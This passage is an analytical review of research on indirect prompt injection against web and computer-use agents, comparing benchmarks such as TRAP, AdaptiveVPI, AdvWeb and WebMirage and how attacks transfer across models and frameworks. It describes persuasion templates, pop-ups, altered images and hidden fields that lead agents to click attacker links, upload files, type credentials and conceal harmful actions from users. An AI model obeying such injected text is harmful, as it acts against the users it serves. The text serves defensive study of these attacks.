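Attackers can also reach an agent through messages that the user has asked it to handle. *VPI-Bench* (Cao et al., ICLR 2026) places injections in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. The injected text openly states the attacker's task and its target. Three language models vote on whether the agent attempted the task and whether it succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues re-tested the pop-ups from *VPI-Bench* on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The browser-use agent tried to follow the injected text in 98.8% of 171 runs but completed the attacker's task in 35.1%. They used a larger Qwen model as the only judge of whether the agent had tried.

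Almost all the failures came from longer instructions. The attack succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the agent only had to upload a file, but in none of 54 when it also had to delete a file afterwards, and in one of 54 when it had to edit one instead. Yet the agent submitted the upload form in at least 53 runs of each kind. If those forms contained the user's file, the attacker would have obtained it even in runs counted as failures.

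### TRAP: 35 ways of asking for one click

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful if the agent clicks an injected button or link and lands on the attacker's site. They score only this first click because, they argue, when an agent starts a harmful task and stops, a judge often can't tell whether it refused or was unable to continue.

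TRAP has 18 user tasks, three on each of six websites that imitate Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, the food-delivery service DoorDash and the freelancing site Upwork. The attacker's text replaces something that another user could have written, such as a restaurant review or the location of a calendar event.

The researchers built 35 templates by combining psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with five ways of manipulating language models. The principles include authority (the text is styled as an official notice), social proof (it says that other people have already taken this step) and unity (it appeals to a shared identity). One manipulation method lists reasoning steps for the agent to adopt as its own plan, another shows examples of earlier compliance, and a third adds a string of odd characters. Pairing every template with every task gives 630 cases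 per model.

| Backbone | User tasks completed without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |

Across all six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. Llama's low rate probably reflects poor navigation, since it completed only 22% of the user's tasks even without an attack. Of the other five, the two best at ordinary tasks were also the hardest to mislead, whereas EIA and WASP suggest that more capable agents are more vulnerable. Korgul and colleagues attribute the two models' resistance to better alignment and robustness. Six models are too few to separate these qualities from general ability, but the results do show that resistance and ability can improve together.

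In 639 runs, the agent encountered the injected text and then used all 35 of its allowed steps, so an attack can apparently waste the user's time even if the agent never clicks where the attacker intended.

Appeals to social proof and consistency each succeeded in about 32% of runs, and appeals to unity in 18%. Three of the manipulation methods succeeded in 30–31% of runs, while plain commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in only 15%. This is consistent with the advertisement tests, where the blunt command failed completely. These success rates are calculated from the paper's figures for each principle's and method's share of the successful attacks, using the 540 runs for each principle and 756 for each method.

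### Buttons, placement and fitted wording

Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes and links for 213. Each task used only one type of control, so this difference may partly reflect the tasks themselves. Korgul and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on a single email task with 35 pairs of injections. Buttons succeeded in 46% of cases against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, and in 66% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Links succeeded in 6% of cases against each of the first two models and 9% against Gemini.

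The experiments don't isolate why buttons work better than links. Perhaps a button looks like one of the site's own controls, whereas a link is more obviously a way to leave the page. Review and comment forms usually don't let people add working buttons, so the lower figures for links may be closer to what a dishonest reviewer could achieve.

Placement mattered at least as much, and text apparently has more influence where the agent looks for its answer. On the LinkedIn copy, the user wanted to know whether a candidate could work in the European Union. An injection in the candidate's About section succeeded in 52% of cases, compared with 9% in the candidate's post in the main feed and 4% in a random post. When the user told the agent to look in the About section, the rate rose to 59%. That rise is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by model doesn't fully match these totals, but in both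 sets of figures injections succeeded far more often in the About section than in the feed.

In the last comparison, Korgul and colleagues tailored the wording to the user's task, changing no more than 20% of the text. For instance, they replaced a general mention of "content" with a mention of the meeting's details. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. The roughly sixfold increase on the calendar task is partly due to the low original rate of 3.3%. The effect also varied between models. On the calendar task, DeepSeek-R1 went from 8.6% to 42.9% and GPT-5 from 2.9% to 5.7%, while on the food-delivery task DeepSeek-R1's rate fell slightly.

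### A false step in the plan

The agents' written reasoning helps explain why tailored wording works. In one TRAP run, DeepSeek-R1 was looking for a deadline in an email when it came across an injected button and concluded that clicking it would reveal the rest of the message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to collect negative reviews, thought a fake notice about terms and conditions was blocking access to them. Both agents were still trying to do what the user wanted, but the injected text had added a false step to their plans.

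A persuasive notice changes the agent's plan, whereas EIA's mirrored fields mislead the agent only at the grounding stage, when it picks an element. In the flight booking from the first section, the agent's next step would change from "type the email address" to "click the verification button". The grounding stage could then work perfectly and find the button the agent had described.

A mirrored field doesn't have to persuade the agent, which is already looking for a field of that kind, but it has to look right and come early in the HTML. A persuasive notice can look nothing like the element the agent was going to use, but it needs a believable connection to the task. Zhang, Yu and Yang found that their pop-ups often failed when the user had asked a question and the answer was already on the page. The agent had no further step to take, so it had no reason to click.

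The pop-ups also gave the agent a specific target to click. The researchers read 100 successful OSWorld attacks by hand and found that about nine in ten of the agent's thoughts repeated the attacker's coordinates or tag number. In another case, the pop-up seemed to influence where the agent clicked without changing its written plan, which was correctly to click the "From" field on an airline's site.

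An agent's written reasons also don't fully explain its behavior. GPT-5 clicked one injected button without giving a reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the same calendar injection twice, and followed it once as an instruction from the page but dismissed it the other time as a distraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the official-sounding notice but reported a friendlier version to the user as likely spam. Korgul and colleagues suggest that its safety training prepared it better for social manipulation than for false authority.

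### Ordinary notices with a harmful destination

AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, leaves out the suspicious wording. Its pop-ups look like notices that people dismiss every day. Two are security checks, two are sign-in prompts, and two are requests for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension. Each has a title, a short text and a single button. The harm comes from the button's destination, which the screenshot doesn't show.

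The button can download a file, open a fake sign-in form or open a page that asks for a permission. Any notice can lead to any of these three outcomes, so a notice asking visitors to prove they are human might start a download. Combining six notices with three outcomes on ten websites gives 180 pages for each type of agent.

The benchmark measures three stages of an attack: Diversion (the agent reaches the attacker's page), Engagement (it interacts with the page) and Compromise (it completes the harmful action). It scores them from web addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, without using a language model as judge. A click on empty space counts as Engagement, but scrolling or going back doesn't. In runs with a sign-in or permission page, every compromised agent had also passed the two earlier stages, so the scores show where the other runs stopped.

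Without a defence, the browser-use agent, again using Qwen3-VL-8B, completed the harmful action in 83.9% of those runs. In nearly all the others, it reached the attacker's page but did nothing there. It also requested the file in all 180 download runs. The computer-use agent's overall Compromise rate was similar, at 92.0%.

Most diverted agents here finished the attacker's task, unlike in WASP, where most did not. They did so with a fairly small model because the attacker's page asked for only one more simple action. Counting clicks, as TRAP and AdInject do, is therefore a reasonable way to estimate harm when the attack requires so little after the click.

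The pages may have made the attack easier than it would be on a live site, because each is a screenshot of a real homepage with the notice drawn on top. A screenshot has no working search box or product links, so an agent looking for the cheapest television probably had little to click except the notice. On a working site, the agent might have avoided the notice. The sign-in results also need some caution, because typing any text counts as a compromise, even an invented username.

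It's also debatable whether the first click is a mistake. Real websites ask visitors to verify themselves or sign in, and a person looking at the same screenshot couldn't see the destination either. The agent has a better chance of noticing something wrong on the next page, where the address no longer belongs to the site it was using. Most of the defences Zhang and colleagues tried barely lowered these rates. The pages they refined against each defence also worked on agents with two other backbone models.

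## Does the same attack work on a different model?

The seller of a guitar can't choose which agents visit the product page. One shopper's agent may run on GPT-5 and another's on a small open model, and either developer may change the model at any time. An attack that works on only one model is therefore a much smaller threat than one that works on many. Most of the success rates in the earlier sections are for the model that the researchers built the attack against.

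Researchers use the word "transfer" for several tests. In frozen transfer, the attacker uses a finished attack built for one model unchanged on another. In re-optimization, the attacker runs the whole method again on the new model, which tests the method rather than the finished attack. In retargeting, the attacker keeps the same model but gives a finished attack a new goal.

Frozen transfer needs no access to the new model, but re-optimization needs as much access as the original attack did. Re-optimizing AdvWeb takes thousands of trial runs on the agent, and re-optimizing a WebMirage photo requires the model's weights.

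### AdvWeb's texts on Gemini

AdvWeb shows how much depends on the kind of test. Xu and colleagues ran all three on SeeAct:

| Test | Injected text | Backbone under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting | same text, new value | GPT-4V, as before | 98.5% |
| Frozen transfer | unchanged from GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.0% |
| Re-optimization | newly trained | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.8% |

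Xu and colleagues use "transferability" both for transfer between models and for tests in which they moved a text to another place in the HTML or to another attribute. The 98.5% comes from the second kind of test, which always used GPT-4V as the backbone. Reading it as transfer between models would overestimate that transfer by about 80 percentage points.

AdvWeb took 100 attack texts that had succeeded on GPT-4V, 25 from each of four kinds of website, and tried them unchanged on Gemini. They succeeded in 60% of cases on medical sites, 8% on cooking sites, 4% on housing sites and 0% on finance sites. Because 15 of the 18 successes were on medical sites, the 18% average doesn't describe any of the four kinds of site well.

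Attack texts with less tuning transferred better. The final version of the paper includes Agent-Attack, an injection written by hand for agents running on GPT-4V. It succeeded in 45.4% of cases on GPT-4V and 25.0% on Gemini. InjecAgent, in which GPT-4 writes the text without feedback from the agent, succeeded in 64.3% on GPT-4V and 28.0% on Gemini. Both did better on Gemini than the texts transferred from AdvWeb, even though all of those had already succeeded against GPT-4V.

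With only 100 texts and such uneven domains, the order of the three attacks could easily change in a larger test. AdvWeb's training seems to have found wording that misleads GPT-4V, and there is no sign that this wording misleads models in general. The medical sites were not simply easy targets on Gemini, since Agent-Attack succeeded there in only 4.8% of cases and InjecAgent in 11.6%.

GCG did worst. This method uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a chosen answer more likely. GPT-4V and Gemini don't expose their gradients, so Xu and colleagues optimized the strings on an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, and used them unchanged. The strings scored 0% on both targets in every domain. This shows a failure to transfer only if the strings worked on LLaVA-NeXT.

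### Altered photos within and across model families

WebMirage, the attack that alters a product photo, shows a similar split between the method and the finished attack. When Han and colleagues optimized new photos for each of five open models in SeeAct, the average success rate was between 86.4% and 92.5% on every model. They then tested whether a photo optimized on one model worked unchanged on others:

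| Photo optimized on | Photo tested on | Success rate | Fall in the loss of the attacker's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same lineage* | | | |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% | 65.7% |
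| *Different family* | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% | 31.6% |

A lineage here means a model and its upgrades and fine-tuned variants. Han and colleagues say such models largely share their vision encoders (the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model) and the steps that prepare an image for the encoder. A developer who upgrades an agent from Phi-3 Vision to Phi-3.5 Vision therefore shouldn't expect the upgrade to disable an attack. Switching to another model family stops most of these photos from working, at least until the attacker optimizes new ones.

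The attacker's command became more likely (its loss fell) in every pairing, including the one in which the agent obeyed only 4.5% of the time. Even after a large increase, the command can remain less likely than another answer, so the agent may not obey it.

In the pairing of Phi-3 Vision and LLaVA-1.5, for example, the photo lowered the loss on LLaVA-1.5 from 1.287 to 0.880. Suppose this is an average per token, as in WebMirage's training, that the command has ten tokens, and that the whole loss comes from the one token that names the attacker's product. The probability of that token then rises from e^(−12.87), or about 0.000003, to e^(−8.80), or about 0.00015. The token is almost 60 times as likely, but the model will still practically never write it. Real losses are spread over several tokens and vary from page to page, so the attack can still occasionally succeed.

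An attacker could try to improve the attack by optimizing one photo on several models at once. This made the CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues much better at changing how GPT-4V described an image, but the attack remained weak against complete agents. Han and colleagues tested photos optimized on a single model, and only against open models, so their results don't show how a WebMirage photo would affect an agent running on a company's private model.

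### Ordinary notices on three models

The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI look like routine security checks and sign-in prompts, and they carried over far better. Zhang and colleagues refined the pages against Qwen3-VL-8B, separately for each defence they studied. They kept the pages that compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs, then used them unchanged on Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B, open models from Google and Meta. The average Compromise rates, with the defences still in place, were:

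| Type of agent | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-use | 96.6% | 84.1% | 94.7% |
| Computer-use | 98.3% | 92.2% | 83.9% |

The averages for Gemma and Muse on the same pages were at most two points higher without a defence, so the figures mostly reflect the change of model.

These high rates may not show much about transfer. The search started from the original notice and stopped as soon as a page worked. Since the original notices already compromised an undefended Qwen in about 90% of runs, many of the "refined" pages were probably the original notices, unchanged. The high rates on Gemma and Muse may mean only that these models also click on unrefined notices. Testing this would require comparing these rates with Gemma's and Muse's rates on the full set of unrefined pages.

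A detector had stopped most of the original notices on the browser-use agent, so most of the 149 pages that got past it must have been rewritten versions. Without a defence, those pages compromised Gemma in 91.3% of runs and Muse in 96.8%. The rewriting evidently didn't make them specific to Qwen, which makes sense because its purpose was to get past the detector, and Qwen already clicked before the rewriting.

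The failures came mostly from one notice, which asks the user to add a browser extension. On the computer-use agent, this notice compromised Muse in 33.3% of runs and Gemma in 68.1%. Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button. This looks more like a habit of Muse than a general ability to recognize attacks, though the effect on the user is the same.

### Do attacks on robust models transfer best?

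Researchers concluded from both TRAP and a large public competition that attacks that beat the most robust models are also the most likely to work on other models. If so, an attacker should develop attacks against the most robust model available.

Korgul and colleagues ran the same 630 combinations of user task and persuasive text on six models. They define the transfer rate from model A to model B as the share of attacks successful on A that also succeeded on B. The average transfer rate to the other five models was 82.5% for attacks that worked on GPT-5 and 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. They take this as evidence that attacks that succeed on more robust models transfer better.

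The counts explain most of this contrast. Let n_A be the number of attacks that succeeded on A, n_B the number that succeeded on B, and n_AB the number that succeeded on both. Then:

transfer from A to B = n_AB / n_A

transfer from B to A = n_AB / n_B

Eighty attacks worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. The transfer rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is therefore 71/80, or 88.8%, and in the other direction it is 71/273, or 26.0%. Both match the published figures. The two rates have the same numerator, so they differ because of their denominators and not because of any special quality of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.

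For each of the other 14 pairs of models in the published matrix, a single whole number of shared attacks also gives both percentages. Every asymmetry in the matrix therefore arises because more attacks succeeded on some models than on others.

The counts also limit how high an average can go. DeepSeek-R1's 273 successes could never all work on GPT-5, which fell for only 80 attacks. Even if all 80 were among the 273, the transfer rate would be 29.3%. The table compares each model's average with the highest average that the counts allow:

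| Source model | User tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks (of 630) | Average transfer | Highest possible average | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 70.4% | 95.4% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 128 | 68.9% | 88.8% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 55.0% | 76.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 51.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
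| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 39.1% | 49.5% | 79% |

The average transfer rate falls steadily as the number of successful attacks rises. This pattern disappears when the rate is measured relative to the maximum, and DeepSeek-R1 then ranks second, behind GPT-5.

Llama 4 Maverick's low attack rate probably reflects poor navigation rather than robustness, yet its attacks transferred slightly better than those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this matrix, a source model apparently produces a high transfer rate if few attacks succeed against it, whatever the reason.

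The overlap between models is still larger than chance would produce. Of all the attacks, 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1, but of those that worked on GPT-5, 89% did. Buttons explain part of that gap, since 77 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 used them. If half of the 630 cases had buttons, about 61% of those attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1, which is well below 89%. Some combinations of task and text are stronger than others and tend to work on several models.

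Testing an attack on one model therefore helps an attacker predict whether it will work on another. An attack that succeeds on GPT-5 has an 89% chance of working on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 76–84% for one that succeeds on any of the other four models. GPT-5 is a slightly better filter, but using it would discard most of the attacks that work on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who cares only about DeepSeek-R1 would find 273 working attacks by testing on it directly, and only 71 of those also succeed on GPT-5.

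### A public competition with 2,679 replayed attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with support from several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

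The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent called tools such as an email service, and in 15 it worked on software. In the other eight, it used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, so most of the results aren't about web agents. In each scenario, participants wrote the text for one fixed place, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to avoid revealing the attack in its final message to the user. Models appeared under random names, so participants couldn't deliberately choose a famous target.

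The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those in the benchmarks because they count every attempt, including early drafts.

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each of the resulting 2,679 attacks once on each of the 13 original models and two others. (Models that can't process images received only the 2,449 attacks that don't require images.) Of the full set, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

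The results depended heavily on the source:

| Source of the attacks | Result on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454 attacks) | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

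Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies.

Unequal vulnerability also explains part of this pattern. If an attack's strength were unrelated to its source model, attacks that succeeded on Opus would work on Qwen about 53% of the time, and those that succeeded on Qwen would work on Opus about 2.5% of the time, because those are the overall rates at which attacks succeed on the two models. The direction of the asymmetry therefore needs no special explanation. The exact calculation from TRAP isn't possible here, because participants wrote different texts for different models and the replayed set is only a sample of the successful attacks.

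But the attacks that succeeded against Opus did work better on other models. On Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the replay, 16% of the whole set worked, compared with at least 44% of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus. Gemini's general vulnerability can't explain that difference, because both figures are for the same model.

The attacks that transferred may have been unusually strong texts. A model on which only one attempt in 200 succeeds filters out weaker attacks, and the ones that succeed will probably work well on other models too. This would be true even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness and some just did it better, so their transfer isn't good evidence for a more fundamental kind of weakness.

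The choice of scenarios could produce the same result. In the competition's two main waves, participants misled Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but misled Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 were the easiest to attack, the attacks that worked on Opus had an advantage on every other model, regardless of their wording. A fairer comparison would use attacks that worked on Opus and attacks that worked on other models in the same scenarios.

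Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate transfer. For example, one person used a nearly identical template in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. That person could adjust each version after seeing how the model responded, so this is closer to a mixture of retargeting and re-optimization than to reusing a fixed attack.

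Finally, an attack that fails on a new model might also fail if rerun on the original one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they came from, many failed, though the success rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or more. If the baseline is that rate rather than 100%, a transfer rate of 44–81% could mean that some of Opus's attacks work as often on other models as they do on Opus. The estimate is also rough, because with only 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

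### Why some attacks carry over and others don't

Text attacks don't always transfer better than image attacks. AdvWeb's injections and GCG's strings, which are both text, transferred about as badly as WebMirage's photos did between model families. But the photos kept most of their effect between models of the same lineage.

A better explanation may be how much an attack depends on the details of one model. Any model that reads English can understand a notice about an expired session. The pattern in a WebMirage photo exploits how one model processes an image rather than conveying a meaning. A related model with the same vision encoder will process the image in nearly the same way, but an unrelated one may not.

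AdvWeb falls somewhere in between. Its texts are readable, but training favored whatever had worked on GPT-4V, and a success sometimes differed from a failure by a single word. There is no reason to expect Gemini to be sensitive to the same words. The competition also hints, more weakly, that an attack's success depends on the model. Texts that imitate a model's reasoning had the highest success rate there, but fell slightly behind several other strategies in the replay. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that different models may expect reasoning in different formats.

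The attacks also have different goals, which could account for much of the gap. An AdaptiveVPI page shows a notice with one button, and clicking it nearly completes the attack. A WebMirage photo has to get the model to name a particular product when several would suit the user. An AdvWeb text has to make the agent output an exact element, operation and value. Even if all three attacks depended equally on the details of one model, AdaptiveVPI would probably succeed most often on a new one.

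The models tested also differ in age and size, from GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash to recent open models. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to build an ordinary notice, a trained text and an altered image with the same goal, and test all three on the same pair of models. None of the comparisons above does this.

### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

EIA and WASP both suggest that more capable models are easier to attack, but in EIA, GPT-4V gave the attacker more data than LLaVA-1.6-Qwen-72B mainly because it was better at filling in forms. For both models, the attack rate in the best setting was about 0.9 times the share of clean pages on which the model filled in the correct field.

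Across the six models in TRAP, the correlation between completing users' tasks and falling for attacks is almost exactly zero. Leaving out Llama 4 Maverick, a weak agent, changes it to −0.73, which would mean that more capable models are harder to mislead. Neither number is reliable with so few models, but the difference illustrates how one weak agent can hide a relationship. An agent can have a low attack rate because it recognizes the attack or because it never gets far enough to click anything.

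The competition offers a larger comparison, in which a model's inability to carry out the harmful action probably matters less. The harmful actions were close to what the agent was already doing, often a single call to a tool it had been using. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so the data are compatible with no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

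Within a family, the more capable model tended to be more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a higher science score and a lower attack success rate than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. That fits the evidence better than a simple rule that capability raises or lowers robustness, but it doesn't identify which part of the training matters.

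These rates understate how often agents take the harmful action, because an attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides the action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria, such as hiding it, in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall 8.5%. Among the Claude models, that second share fell from 41.9% for Haiku to 23.7% for Opus. Opus's low attack success rate is therefore partly due to it telling the user about harmful actions it had already taken.

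Newer models also do better against old attacks. In the replay, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks had been selected for beating it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others must have worked too, which is more than twice the newer model's rate. The 16% only measures how often attacks work when reused unchanged, since nobody in the competition had a chance to adapt one to Gemini 3 Pro. Adapted attacks might succeed far more often, as AdvWeb's success rate on Gemini 1.5 rose from 18.0% to 99.8% when its developers trained it on that model.

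## Does the same attack work in a different agent framework?

Two agent frameworks can give the same model very different views of a page. One might send a screenshot with numbered boxes, while another sends a text outline. The same attack can therefore work in one agent and fail in the other, either because the attacker's content never reaches the model or because the framework can't use the model's answer.

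As with a change of model, the results depend on what the attacker reuses. Five projects tried related attacks in more than one framework or page format, but only some of them reused a finished attack:

| Attack | What the researchers reused | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| AdInject | the same advertisement | the page format |
| TRAP | the same injected text | the page format |
| Task-naming pop-ups | a template, fitted to each request and screen | the page format and part of the pop-up |
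| AdaptiveVPI | the same six notices | the way the agent selects a target, the screen size and the sign-in layout |
| WebMirage | the method, with newly optimized photos | the framework |

### What can change around the same backbone

An agent that works only from screenshots never receives text hidden in an HTML attribute, and one that works only from an accessibility tree never receives altered pixels in a product photo. Both receive a visible notice written as ordinary page text.

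The designs of the agents therefore suggest the following pattern:

| Attack | SeeAct (screenshot, then HTML) | Accessibility tree only | Screenshot with tags or an element list | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text or form field | can affect grounding only | can affect the whole decision if the tree includes it | can affect the decision if the framework passes the text on | no effect |
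| Altered photo | can affect both stages | no effect without a captioner | can work if the model names the right label | can work if the model gives the right position |
| Visible notice | can affect both stages | works as text | works as text, picture or both | works as a picture |

The attack's success also depends on whether the agent plans an action and chooses a page element in separate calls, as SeeAct does. If an agent made both decisions in one call, the model could read hidden text before deciding what to type. EIA's attempt to steal the user's whole request never worked with an invisible field in SeeAct. It might work more often in such an agent, though the original experiments can't confirm this.

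Labels and answer formats matter most for attacks that use altered images. SeeAct labels its candidate elements with letters, while WebVoyager uses numbers. A seller might optimize a guitar photo on SeeAct until the model reliably answers with the guitar's letter. If the photo also pushes the model toward a letter in WebVoyager, WebVoyager's code finds no number in the answer and the browser clicks nothing. To work there, the photo would have to make the model prefer the guitar and answer with its number, a format the attacker never trained on.

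A notice that tells the agent to press a button avoids this problem, because each framework has its own way of referring to the button. The attacker loses this advantage if the notice identifies the button by a tag number, which only some frameworks use.

Frameworks also process screenshots differently, and may resize them, crop them or add Set-of-Mark tags. These changes could disrupt an optimized pixel pattern but would rarely make a large notice illegible.

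### One advertisement in several page formats

AdInject comes closest to changing only the framework. Wang and colleagues showed the same advertisement to the same basic agent and varied the page format. They wrote the text without testing it on any agent, so the attack was frozen. The advertisement was a real element of the page, so each framework could process it as usual.

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent clicked the advertisement. The tests covered 72 tasks on VisualWebArena and 43 browser tasks on OSWorld, with three runs of each task. The OSWorld figures combine the paper's results for tasks on websites and tasks in the browser's own menus.

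| Benchmark and page format | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, tree only | 73.2% | 37.9% | 31.5% |
| VisualWebArena, tree and screenshot | 93.5% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark | 94.0% | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| OSWorld, screenshot only | 89.1% | 40.3% | 55.0% |
| OSWorld, tree and screenshot | 90.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |
| OSWorld, Set-of-Mark | 81.4% | 48.8% | 59.7% |

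On VisualWebArena, adding a screenshot to the tree raised the attack's success rate by 20 to 36 percentage points. The advertisement claimed to be covering needed content, and the screenshot may have made this more believable by showing a box over the page, while the tree only listed the box's text among the other elements.

The agents also completed more ordinary tasks when they had both the tree and the screenshot. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 44.9% of its tasks with both and 25.9% with the tree alone. Adding the screenshot apparently helped the agent find the elements it needed, as well as the attacker's button.

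No format was consistently the safest. Set-of-Mark lowered Claude 3.5's click rate by 27 points on VisualWebArena compared with the tree and screenshot, but it produced that model's highest rate on OSWorld. The differences on OSWorld are small enough that some may be due to chance. Even the lowest rate in the table is 31.5%, so a developer can't rely on changing the page format to stop agents from clicking this advertisement.

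Korgul and colleagues found less variation when they gave TRAP's agents screenshots, HTML and accessibility trees, alone and in combination. They noticed "very small differences" in task completion and attack success. They chose the accessibility tree for the main tests because it was cheap and worked with the widest range of models.

The two results may differ because of the content of the injected text. An agent can read much the same TRAP message in any format, but AdInject's text contains a claim about the page's layout that a screenshot can seem to confirm. This explanation is a guess, because the two projects also used different models and websites.

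### Pop-ups for agents that read text or only see pixels

Zhang, Yu and Yang tested their pop-ups on two kinds of OSWorld agent. One received only a screenshot, while the other received a screenshot with Set-of-Mark tags and an accessibility tree. The researchers fitted each pop-up to the user's request and to the kind of agent, so they weren't testing one unchanged attack on both.

With the full pop-up, the kind of agent made little difference. Across the five models, the screenshot agents clicked the pop-up in 80.0–100.0% of steps and the Set-of-Mark agents in 88.7–95.3%. Gemini 1.5 had the largest gap between its two agents, 8.7 points, with the screenshot agent clicking less often.

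The two kinds of agent responded quite differently once the researchers weakened the pop-up. With GPT-4-Turbo as the backbone, the results were:

| Pop-up | Screenshot only | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with coordinates | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Told to click, but given no coordinates | 11.3% | 72.8% |
| Given random coordinates | 11.8% | 13.7% |
| Virus warning instead of the user's task | 90.0% | 58.3% |
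| Guess at the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% |
| Banner marking it as an advertisement | 66.5% | 77.9% |

The missing coordinates had the largest effect. A screenshot agent has to work out where to click, and general-purpose models were bad at this at the time. The default pop-up included its own position, so the agent didn't have to work it out. In the Set-of-Mark agent, the framework had already numbered the pop-up, so the model didn't need the coordinates.

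This weakness isn't reliable protection for developers. In AdaptiveVPI, a newer, fairly small model working only from screenshots usually found the attacker's button without printed coordinates.

The virus warning had the opposite pattern. The screenshot agent tended to click it to deal with the supposed virus before returning to the user's task. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that safety training on text made the Set-of-Mark agent more cautious, because that agent also received the warning as text in the accessibility tree.

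In the successful attacks that the researchers read by hand, screenshot agents' written thoughts mentioned the pop-up's "OK" button in 52% of cases and its summary of the user's task in 2%, compared with 6% and 62% for Set-of-Mark agents. This difference could be because only the Set-of-Mark agent received the alternative text, which repeated the summary but not the word "OK". When the researchers left the alternative text empty, the Set-of-Mark agent's click rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1%.

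The full pop-up works in both frameworks partly because it contains parts that suit each one. An attacker who tested on a Set-of-Mark agent and removed every part that seemed unnecessary might remove the coordinates, and the pop-up would then rarely work on a screenshot agent.

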